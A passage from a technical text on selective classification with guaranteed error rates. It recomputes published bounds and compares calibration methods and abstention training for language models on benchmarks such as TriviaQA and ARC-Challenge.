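| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 1.5 trillion |

Lowering the target risk tenfold takes ten times as many examples, but lowering the failure probability fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, raises the first entry only from 299 to 688. These figures count accepted examples, so a model that answers half of its inputs needs about twice as many labelled ones. They also assume that the model makes no errors on those examples. A model with a true selective risk of 0.5%, half the target in the first row, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 examples without an error. At a target risk of one in a million, the labels would also have to be almost perfect, because a wrong label on a correct answer counts as an error.

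### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv call their algorithm Selection with Guaranteed Risk, or SGR. It sorts the *m* calibration examples by confidence and starts with the threshold at the middle one, so that the model answers the more confident half. It counts the errors in that half and solves the equation for the bound *b*. If *b* is below the target risk, SGR lowers the threshold to the middle of the less confident half, so that the model answers more. Otherwise it raises the threshold to the middle of the more confident half. Each further step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ *m* steps. Since the bound could fail at any step, SGR divides the failure probability δ equally among them. With 5,000 examples there are 13 steps, and each uses δ/13.

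This example uses the character reader with a target risk of 5%, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 calibration characters. It assumes that the error rates on those characters match the true rates, and that the scores order the characters at random within each of the four groups. The search has 14 steps, so each step gets a failure probability of about 0.0036.

| Step | Characters answered | Errors | Bound | Next move |
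| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,000 | 150 | 3.7% | answer more |
| 2 | 7,500 | 650 | 9.6% | answer fewer |
| 3 | 6,250 | 400 | 7.3% | answer fewer |
| 4 | 5,625 | 275 | 5.7% | answer fewer |
| 5 | 5,312 | 212 | 4.8% | answer more |

The remaining steps narrow the search to about 5,380 characters, or 54% coverage. If the team knew the true error rates, it could answer 57%, three points more.

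As printed, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and that threshold's bound, even if the bound is above the target. The code that Geifman and El-Yaniv released adds a step that goes back to the last threshold whose bound met the target, if there was one. If there wasn't, the code still returns a threshold, so the user has to compare the bound with the target.

### Recomputing the 2017 results

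In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with δ = 0.001 throughout. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's five most likely. With a guaranteed error of at most 2%, ResNet-50 answered almost 60% of the images, and VGG-16, an older network, answered 53.5%.

However, the printed bounds do not follow from the printed equation. In the first CIFAR-10 row, which has a target of 1%, the classifier accepted 78.22% of about 5,000 calibration images and got 0.79% of those wrong, or 31 errors among 3,911 images. With δ = 0.001 divided over 13 steps, the equation gives a bound of 1.48%, but the paper prints 0.99%. The division doesn't explain the difference, because even the undivided δ gives about 1.3%. If the true selective risk were 0.99%, a calibration set would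 yield 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, while the procedure allows a probability of only 0.008%. The equation would certify a 1% bound with 3,911 accepted images only if the classifier made at most 17 errors.

The last column of the next table repeats this calculation for other rows.

| Network and data | Target | Test coverage | Test error | Printed bound | Recomputed bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
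| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.48% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% | 2.00% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, one guess | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% | 10.00% | 10.6% |

The released code does not reproduce the printed bounds either. It solves the equation by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between the observed error rate and 1 until the answer is accurate enough, and it also gives 1.48% for the first row. Up to rounding, all 38 bounds in the paper equal the observed error rate plus 1/2^k of the distance from that rate to 1, for some whole number k. For the first row, the observed error rate is 31/3,911, and adding 1/512 of the distance to 1 gives 0.0099. A bisection passes through exactly these values if it keeps moving down, so an earlier version of the solver probably stopped too soon,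 though the released code does not show why.

The test errors all stayed below the printed bounds, but the test sets were too small to show whether the true risks do too. In the first row, the classifier made about 36 errors on 3,930 test answers. By the same equation with δ = 0.05, its true selective risk could be as high as 1.2%. The mistake in the printed numbers does not affect the algorithm, but it means that the reported coverages have looser guarantees than the paper gives. At 78.6% coverage on CIFAR-10, the bound on selective risk is about 1.5%, and guaranteeing 1% would require a stricter threshold.

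### Does dividing the failure probability suffice?

The proof of SGR's guarantee has a gap as well. It applies the binomial bound to each threshold as if it were fixed in advance, then adds up the failure probabilities of the 13 steps. But the threshold at the second step depends on the errors counted at the first, so the search may reach a threshold because the sample happened to contain unusually few errors there. By the last step, the search could be at any of thousands of thresholds, and a sum over 13 steps does not account for all of them.

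A safe fix is to divide δ by the number of possible thresholds, here 5,000. The bound depends on δ only through its logarithm, so it rises modestly, from 1.48% to about 1.8% for the first CIFAR-10 row.

Dividing by 13 is enough if the true selective risk never falls as coverage grows. Under this assumption, all thresholds above some cut-off are safe, meaning that their true selective risk is within the target, and all those below it are unsafe. If the search ends at an unsafe threshold, that threshold must have passed, meaning that its bound was below the target. No safe threshold can have failed before the first unsafe one passed, because the search would then have moved up and tested only safe thresholds from there on. Every earlier test was therefore correct, and the search reached that first unsafe threshold by the same route as a search using the true risks. That route contains at most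 13 thresholds and does not depend on which answers happened to be wrong, so summing the error probabilities over 13 steps covers every way to fail.

This argument supports the claim that selective risk is within the target, but it does not prove the paper's stronger theorem that all 13 bounds hold at once. The assumption about selective risk holds for an ideal score but can fail for a trained network.

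Another, smaller flaw is that SGR sets each threshold to the score of a calibration example and then counts that example among the accepted ones, although it is not a random draw from them. Leaving it out of the count fixes this but leaves one fewer example.

### Testing a fixed list in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by fixing the list of thresholds before looking at the calibration set. In their selective classification experiments, the list runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. For each threshold, the procedure computes a p-value, which is the probability that the model would make as few errors as it did, or fewer, if its selective risk were exactly at the target. The threshold passes if the p-value is at most δ. For a single threshold, this is equivalent to checking whether the exact binomial bound is within the target.

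With 1,001 thresholds, some unsafe ones could pass by luck. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below δ/1,001 for each threshold. A better method is to test the thresholds in order, from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, because otherwise it stops there or earlier. The position of that first unsafe threshold does not depend on the calibration set, so it passes with probability at most δ. The certificate remains valid even if selective risk rises and falls along the list, though the procedure may then stop early and lose some coverage.

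After the tests, a team may use any criterion to choose among the thresholds that passed, including performance on the same calibration set, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

If the procedure starts with a very high threshold, it stops before certifying anything, because that threshold accepts too few examples to pass even without errors. With a target of 1% and δ = 0.001, the first threshold tested has to accept at least 688 examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds that accept fewer than 25, which is enough for the looser target in their experiment. They also describe a version that starts from several points along the list and divides δ among them, so that one early failure does not end the search.

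In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for validation, with a target risk of 15% and δ = 0.1, and repeated the random split 100 times. Across their experiments, testing in a fixed order certified much more than the Bonferroni correction did. Bounds that hold for every threshold simultaneously did poorly, which they expected because such bounds solve a harder problem than necessary. A related experiment on CIFAR-10 set limits on two error rates, one for wrongly rejecting ordinary images as foreign and one for prediction sets that miss the right class. One version of the procedure exceeded a limit in 10% of the 1,000 random splits, the maximum that δ = 0.1 allows.

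### Bounds on the average error

SGR and Learn then Test promise that most calibration sets lead to a safe threshold. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, makes a weaker promise: the expected loss on the next input is at most a target α, averaged over calibration sets as well as inputs. In its original form it needs a loss that never rises as the threshold goes up. Joint error qualifies, because a higher threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but cannot turn an abstention into a wrong answer. For joint error, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

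$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where *n* now counts all calibration examples and *k* those that the model answers and gets wrong. Adding 1 to *k* treats the next input as a certain error. With no errors and a target of 1%, 99 examples are enough, compared with 299 for the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05. The saving comes from the weaker promise.

Selective risk does not fit this scheme because raising the threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten inputs and its most confident answer is the only wrong one. Raising the threshold enough to remove five right answers doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, reformulates the problem with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. At any fixed threshold that accepts some inputs, the average loss is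 at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. When the threshold rises past an example, that example's loss falls from 1 to α if the answer was wrong and rises from 0 to α if it was right.

Without monotonicity, the original method can fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a known example. Suppose the target loss is 10% and there are 100 calibration examples. The first 100 thresholds each have a true loss of 15%, and one last threshold has no loss. Each bad threshold has about a 5.5% chance of looking acceptable. If the thresholds succeed or fail independently, at least one of the bad ones almost certainly looks acceptable, and the method picks a bad threshold. This example is extreme because it assumes independence. In selective classification, neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same examples, so they tend to look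 good or bad together.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that does not depend on such details. With *m* thresholds and *n* independent examples, and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

provided that the last threshold on the list is safe. They also show that, for this selection rule, no general bound can shrink faster than √(ln *m*/*n*). With 100 thresholds, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.8 for 10,000. A team can subtract the excess from its target in advance, but for a target of 1% the result stays negative until the calibration set has about 32,000 examples. The theorem is therefore more useful for targets of 10% or 20% than for small risks.

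Angelopoulos obtains smaller corrections by measuring how far a single example can move the threshold. Put the calibration set and the next input together in one pool of *n* + 1 examples. A threshold chosen from the whole pool meets the target on the pool by construction. The actual threshold comes from only *n* of the examples, but if removing any one of them hardly moves it, the expected loss is almost the same. For selective classification, the excess β satisfies

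$$\beta \le \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1},$$

where *K* is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which removing one example shifts the threshold. *K* is small if the error rate crosses the target cleanly as the model accepts more inputs. It can be large if the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the ranking, because one example may then move the threshold from one end of the stretch to the other. With 1,000 examples, a target of 10% and an average *K* of 3, the excess is at most about 0.5 points.

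This β is an excess in the rewritten loss. Dividing it by coverage gives the excess in selective risk, so at 50% coverage, a β of 0.006 allows selective risk to exceed the target by 1.2 percentage points. The paper's corollary subtracts β from the guaranteed accuracy without this division, so its guarantee is slightly too strong whenever the model abstains.

Angelopoulos compared the methods on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among answered images. The estimated β was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy was just below 90% for the uncorrected method and slightly above 90% for the corrected one. Learn then Test, with δ = 0.1, was much more conservative, and its results varied more. This is expected because its guarantee must hold for most calibration sets, not just on average across them. The corrected method relies on an estimate of β from resampling the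 calibration set, and Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is reliable.

The guarantee that holds for most calibration sets is more relevant to a team that calibrates once and then uses the model for years, because the team has only one calibration set. A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets makes more sense for an organisation that recalibrates often or runs many models, and cares about its total number of errors.

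### Certifying risk and coverage together

None of the bounds so far applies to coverage, the fraction of inputs the model answers. Coverage is easier to certify than risk because it requires no labels. In the first CIFAR-10 row, the model accepted 3,911 of 5,000 images, which implies coverage of at least 76% at a fixed threshold with δ = 0.001. A team with plenty of unlabelled inputs could easily tighten this bound. It is harder to guarantee both a risk ceiling and a coverage floor when the team chose the threshold by looking at risk and coverage.

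*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) first sets one threshold so that the model accepts at least the required share of inputs, then applies conformal risk control to the accepted inputs alone. The method returns a set of classes for each accepted input and can enlarge the sets until the loss is low enough. It can therefore meet the risk target even when coverage is fixed, but some accepted inputs get several classes instead of one answer.

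Conformal methods need the calibration examples and the new input to be interchangeable. Selection can break this requirement, because the new input is treated differently from the calibration examples if their scores alone determine the first threshold. One version of the method therefore recomputes the threshold with each new input included. Another version needs less computation because it computes the threshold once from the calibration set, and it gives a high-probability guarantee instead. In experiments on two public datasets, Xu and colleagues found that the two versions performed almost identically.

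Yu and Liu's joint certificate for selective risk, coverage and net value (the value of the answers minus the cost of abstentions) keeps the selective risk itself as the target and allows the loss to be non-monotone. A team trains the model on one part of its data, uses a second part to fix a list of candidate settings, and reserves a third part for the certificate. Each setting has one threshold for the output and one for abstaining. For each setting, the algorithm assigns every example a value of 0 if the model abstains and its loss minus the target α if the model answers. When answers can only be right or wrong, this is Angelopoulos's loss shifted down by α, so an average of zero or less means the selective risk is at most α.

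The algorithm computes an upper bound on that average and exact binomial lower bounds on coverage. It keeps the settings that satisfy both requirements and returns the one with the highest guaranteed net value. This choice is valid because the algorithm splits the failure probability among all settings and all three quantities. The upper bound on risk uses the observed variance, which is low when the model accepts few inputs, so halving the coverage floor widens the theoretical safety margin by a factor of about 1.4. A margin based only on the range of the loss would double.

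The theorem also requires a minimum number of examples, about 3,200 with 35 candidate settings, a coverage floor of 10% and δ = 0.05. Another part of the theorem compares the chosen setting with the best one available, but Yu and Liu acknowledge that this part gives no guarantee at their main operating points. In experiments on COCO, a set of photographs in which the model labels every pixel, the method certified 22 points more coverage than a baseline using Hoeffding's inequality. On a similar dataset, ADE20K, the simpler baseline did better.

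The result can be "infeasible" either because the model cannot meet the requirements or because the calibration set is too small to show that it can. With a risk ceiling of 5% and a coverage floor of 60%, the character reader fails however many examples the team collects, because its lowest possible selective risk at that coverage is 5.8%. The team then needs a better model or looser requirements. With a floor of 50%, the reader could answer the crisp and faded characters at a true risk of 3%. But a calibration set of 1,000 characters would contain only about 500 of those, with about 15 errors. If the team divided a δ of 0.05 over ten thresholds, the exact binomial bound would be 5.6%, which is above the ceiling, so the team would need more labels.

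## Bounds for answers from language models

Computing a certificate requires a confidence score for each calibration example and a judgment of whether the model's answer was right. For an image classifier, the score comes from the class weights and the judgment comes from the label. Both are harder to get for a language model that writes free text, because it has no fixed list of classes over which to spread its confidence, and its answer can be right without matching the reference word for word. Once a team has chosen a score and a judge, the bounds from the previous section still work, but they limit only what the judge counts as an error.

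### Judging free text

Three 2026 papers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short reference answers. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched one of the listed answers exactly, ignoring details such as articles and punctuation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used a second language model to compare the answer with the reference. Dong and Shinnou, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, computed a sentence-similarity score and counted answers with scores of at least 0.6 as correct.

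| Judge | Error rate when the model answers everything |
| --- | --- |
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| Second language model | about 40% |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 12.5% |

When answers were judged by similarity, the model could answer every question within a 15% error limit, but when an exact match was required, it had to decline about two-thirds of the questions to bring its error rate down to 20%. The judging standard may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts and the selection of questions also differed.

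The relation between judged and true error is simple. Among answered questions, let *a* be the share that are wrong but pass the judge, and *b* the share that are right but fail. Then

$$\text{true selective risk} = \text{judged selective risk} + a - b,$$

so a certificate with a ceiling of *r\** guarantees a true selective risk of at most *r\** + *a*.

Zhang and colleagues compared five judges with human labels on 300 outputs. Their own judge, gpt-oss-20b, had the lowest agreement with people, at 91%, but it passed only one output that people had not marked as correct. Nearly all its other disagreements were correct answers that it rejected. Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with people slightly more often, at 92.3%, but passed 21 outputs (7%) that people had not marked as correct. If that rate also held among answered questions, a certified error rate of 5% could be a true rate of 12%. For a certificate,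 a judge's overall agreement therefore matters less than how often it passes wrong answers. Even gpt-oss-20b's one case in 300 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6%, by the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05.

An overly strict judge reduces coverage. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped calibration labels on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At a target risk of 10%, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 84.9% with clean labels to 56.6% with 5% of labels flipped and 8.5% with 10% flipped. With 10% flipped, even a perfect set of answers would appear to contain 10% errors.

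Salem and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make the method more cautious rather than less safe. This holds when labels are flipped at random, because most accepted answers are right, so most flips mark right answers as wrong. But a lenient judge marks some wrong answers as correct, which makes the certificate too optimistic.

### Confidence scores for text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. The confidence score that requires the least computation is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer's tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared this score with three others.

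One method, called P(True), shows the model its own answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". A related approach, which they did not test, asks the model to state its confidence in words or as a number.

Semantic entropy uses repeated samples. Zhang and colleagues drew ten further answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If a share *p_c* of the samples falls in group *c*, the entropy is

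$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Lower entropy means higher confidence. If all ten samples are "Paris", the entropy is 0, and if eight are "Paris" and two are "Lyon", it is 0.50. Ten samples have only 42 possible combinations of group sizes, so many questions have the same entropy, and Zhang and colleagues chose at random among those tied at the threshold. Entropy also cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

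The last score comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. It adds little computation per question, but training it requires answers that a judge has already graded.

Zhang and colleagues compared the first three scores by the share of withheld answers that were wrong. Averaged over three models and three question sets, this share was 59% for token probabilities, 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, token probabilities did little better than chance, since 44% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with about 40% of all answers.

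Wang and colleagues got much better results from token probabilities with the same model and benchmark. In their test, a randomly chosen right answer scored above a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues had the model reason step by step before answering. That reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are probable whether or not the reasoning was sound.

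Results for probes conflict too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the probe was the most consistent of the four scores. On ARC-Challenge, Salem and colleagues could certify only 5% coverage with a probe, against 84.9% with the probability of the chosen option. A team therefore has to compare scores on its own questions and use separate data for the certificate.

### A complete procedure

Dong and Shinnou combined these parts into a procedure they call CIC. They tested it on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the model's answer, its semantic entropy over ten samples, and whether the answer was right. They then split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half.

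The procedure computes an upper confidence bound on selective risk at each candidate threshold and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable. Dong and Shinnou repeated the random split 100 times. The table shows some of their results with the exact binomial bound, averaged over the splits that produced a threshold.

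| Model and benchmark | Error with no abstention | Target 5%: error / coverage | Splits with no threshold | Target 10%: error / coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 21.2% | 4.3% / 57.2% | 0 | 9.2% / 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 4.1% / 39.1% | 0 | 9.0% / 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5.5% / 4.1% | 86 | 7.1% / 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 12.5% | 3.7% / 39.0% | 4 | 9.1% / 83.3% |
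| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 4.2% / 71.6% | 0 | 9.0% / 93.7% |

The choice of bound mattered most at the strict target. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, Hoeffding's inequality produced no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The exact bound produced one in every split for three of those six. Vicuna-7B was the only model for which the exact bound almost always failed.

The theorem behind CIC requires a list of *K* thresholds fixed in advance and allows each a failure probability of δ/*K*. The printed algorithm instead tests every calibration question's score as a threshold, each at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this as testing in a fixed order, the approach used in Learn then Test. But that approach stops at the first failure, while their algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm. If the scores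 rank answers at random and the model's error rate is just above the target, the chance that at least one of thousands of thresholds passes is several times δ.

The experiments do not show whether this happened. An average error below the target is weak evidence for a guarantee that should hold for nearly every calibration set. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with a 10% target, the error averaged 9.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about one split in ten exceeded the target, though chance variation in the test half would explain some of this.

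With Vicuna-13B and a 5% target, only 14 splits produced a threshold, and the average error in those splits was 5.5%. This can happen because δ limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate across all calibration sets, not the share of issued certificates that are false. When a model can barely meet a target, or cannot meet it at all, the calibration sets that pass tend to be those in which it made unusually few errors by chance.

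Wang and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model is wrong 40% of the time, its score is unrelated to its errors, and the target error rate is 20%. With 20 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, their check passes only if all 20 answers are right, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. Every certificate it issues is false, because the model's true error rate is still 40%. A team that tries many models or scores until one passes is selecting for these lucky results, unless it divides δ among all its attempts.

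### Controlling the error averaged over calibration sets

Wang and colleagues' method gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the ratio of average accepted errors to average accepted answers, with both averages taken over calibration sets. Suppose the target is 10%, and half of all calibration sets lead to a threshold with 60% coverage and 5% error, while the other half lead to one with 40% coverage and 15% error. The ratio is 0.045/0.5, or 9%, so the guarantee holds even though half of the calibration sets produce a model with a 15% error rate, which a high-probability bound would rule out.

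An earlier method for the same target went through the calibration answers from most to least confident and kept a running total. For a target of α, it subtracted α for each right answer and added 1 − α for each wrong one. It then chose the most permissive threshold at which the total was −1 or lower. Wang and colleagues constructed a distribution on which this method exceeds the target. With 25 calibration examples and a target of 20%, exact enumeration gives an error ratio of 20.8%.

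Their own method starts from an "anchor", a strict threshold already known to be safe. The anchor's margin is its coverage multiplied by the gap between its selective risk and the target. For example, an anchor with 67% coverage and 5.4% error has a margin of about 0.098 under a 20% target. The method may then relax the threshold past the next *h* calibration scores, and it chooses the most permissive threshold at which the running total is still low enough.

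In the simpler of two versions, the limit on *h* comes from a worst-case calculation. A new question falls among those *h* scores with probability at most *h*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration examples. Each extra answer adds at most 1 − α to the expected total. Apart from a tiny correction for calibration sets on which the anchor itself looks unsafe, the method therefore needs

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,h}{n+1} \le \text{margin}.$$

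In one run with 2,738 calibration questions, a certified margin of about 0.081 allowed the threshold to move past 275 scores.

The version that gives stability-compensated calibration its name uses a different argument, built on Angelopoulos's. It limits how much the threshold can change when one example is removed, and requires a lower running total to offset that change. With the same anchor and a target of at most one-third, the simpler version accepts every answer that this one does.

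Both versions assume that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the model and score stay fixed. They also need a true margin, which a team certifies on a separate set of labelled examples with probability at least 1 − δ. Because δ applies only to this certification, the guarantee is still about an average.

The weaker guarantee added little coverage in the experiments. On CommonsenseQA with a 20% error target, Qwen2.5-32B answered 67.3% of questions at the anchor, 74.5% with the stability argument and 77.5% with the simpler version. Yet this model was wrong on only 16% of questions, so it could have met the target by answering everything. Most of the loss came from choosing the anchor with the largest margin, since coverage was 99.97% with the most permissive anchor that passed. On TriviaQA, none of the four models answered any questions at this target with the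 stability argument. Learn then Test answered more questions than the simpler version in 51 of 60 combinations of model, benchmark and target, even though its guarantee applies to the threshold actually chosen.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A threshold leaves the decision to abstain outside the model. The model can be asked to decide instead, but prompting alone often fails. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models of up to 14 billion parameters to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They sampled five attempts at each problem to find out what each model could solve. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

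The choices were scored by macro F1, which averages accuracy measures for the two decisions and equals 1 when every choice is correct. Four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on mathematics. A model that can solve 82% of problems and always chooses to try would score 0.45. Two OLMo2 models did better, at 0.67 and 0.74.

Training improved these choices but could damage the model. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to output only the correct decision, it kept 13% of its ability to solve the mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised its score from 0.51 to 0.80 without reducing that ability. Thresholding semantic entropy over five sampled answers scored slightly lower, at 0.75, and required the model to write full answers first.

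Zhang and colleagues tested whether training of this kind beats a threshold at the same coverage. One of the methods they tested, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value *s* for "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so it should answer when *p* is above (1 + *s*)/2, which is Chow's rule. Setting *s* to 0.5, 0 or −0.5 should therefore set the cut-off at 75%, 50% or 25%, but the coverage of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9%. Training thus gives little control over how often a model abstains, and each attempt to change that rate takes another training run.

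To make a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues set each threshold so that the untrained model answered as many questions as the trained one. They then split the resulting selective risk into parts:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{\varphi} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here φ is coverage and *r*₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention. *G*_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of answered questions. *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

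For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL had a selective risk of 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for a semantic-entropy threshold on the original model. But the threshold was slightly better at selecting which answers to withhold, since 86.8% of those it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 86.2% for TruthRL. TruthRL's whole advantage came from better answers, which reduced selective risk by 6.1 points. The averages over all nine combinations of model and benchmark were similar. This matches the earlier finding that specialised training of image classifiers mostly improved the classifiers rather than the selection.

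The natural next step is to train for accuracy alone and then apply a threshold. The table gives the average selective risk at each trained method's coverage. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning with adjustable rewards for abstaining.

| Compared with | Trained abstention | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
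| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, *s* = 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The accuracy-trained model with a probe has a small and uneven advantage over TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons across all three reward settings. Its selective risk was about 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B, but 0.3 points higher on average for the other two models. The stronger argument for a threshold is that a team can adjust it. The decisions of a model trained to abstain are fixed, so the exact binomial bound applies directly, with no search over thresholds. But if the bound is above the target, the team can only filter the answers further or retrain.

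Accuracy training often made the original confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe after training. A team that updates its model also needs a new calibration run for its certificate.

### What an average conceals

A certificate for all questions together can hold even when the error rate in one group is high. Salem and colleagues studied this on ARC-Challenge with three small models, a target risk of 10% and δ = 0.05. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's confidence in its chosen option. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers from each group, then tested it on a mix of 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard questions, and repeated this over 500 random splits.

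| Model | Splits over 10% error after the shift, one threshold | Same, separate thresholds | Coverage without shift, one threshold | Same, hierarchical method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 29.4% | 8.4% |

The paper's introduction describes the 47% as violations of the per-group budget, but in its evaluation the figure is the share of splits in which the overall error rate exceeded 10%. With a single threshold, the worst group's error rate exceeded 10% more often, in 70% to 96% of splits, depending on the model and on whether the mix had shifted.

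Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 11% of splits even without a shift, so the shift does not account for all of the 47%. These violations probably occurred because Salem and colleagues chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the choice, and because they measured error on only about 500 answered test questions, which adds more than a percentage point of random variation. They attribute the violations to a loose bound on a small calibration set, but a loose bound should produce fewer violations.

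Defining difficulty by the same score that sets the threshold is also somewhat circular. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of splits.

Separate thresholds for the three groups fixed the problem for two of the models. The full method also arranges the groups in a tree, with broader groups above narrower ones, and divides δ among all of them so that every guarantee holds at once. It first tests a question against the threshold of its narrowest group. If the question fails, or if that group had too little data for a certificate, the method tries the next broader group. It calibrates each broader group only on questions that no narrower group accepted, since those are the ones the broader group will receive. The guarantee strictly requires separate data for each level, but Salem and colleagues reused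 the same data in their main experiments. They estimate that separate data would have reduced coverage by up to 5.5 points.

The hierarchical method eliminated violations for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in the test without a shift, but coverage fell by 37 points and 22 points, respectively. Their error rates fell to about 2%, far below the 10% allowed. The character reader shows why limiting the error rate in each group reduces coverage so much. It can answer smudged characters under an overall limit of 9%, but not when the same limit applies to each group, so its coverage drops from 75% to 50%. If the groups are narrow bands of confidence, a limit on each band comes close to Chow's rule, which limits the chance of error on each answer.

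Salem and colleagues then tested how much of the benefit came from the groups themselves. They tightened the single threshold until the model answered only as many questions as it did under the hierarchical method. The two methods protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The hierarchical method's advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage from calibration data, whereas the single threshold was set to match the coverage the hierarchical method had already found.

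Each group needs enough calibration questions, which limits how finely the questions can be divided. With δ = 0.05 split among the five groups in the ARC-Challenge tree, certifying a 10% error ceiling for a group takes at least 44 answered calibration questions with no errors. With 57 subjects and three difficulty levels in each, it would take about 80 per group. The ceilings also apply only to errors among answered questions, so a group on which the model does badly can meet its ceiling with almost no questions answered.

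## How the bound degrades when the inputs change

All the bounds so far assume that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration set. This assumption rarely holds for long. For example, printers wear out and customers ask about new products. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what has changed and by how much.

### The step that fails

The exact binomial bound uses the errors on the calibration set to put an upper limit on *r*, the model's selective risk. The limit applies to future inputs only if their selective risk is also *r*. When a distribution shift changes the selective risk, the calibration errors still reflect only the calibration distribution. The bound holds for that distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, but it no longer applies to the inputs the model receives.

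A larger calibration set or a smaller δ therefore doesn't help. Ten times as many characters from the old printer would only tighten the bound on that printer's error rate. Conformal methods fail for a similar reason, since they need the new input to be interchangeable with the calibration examples.

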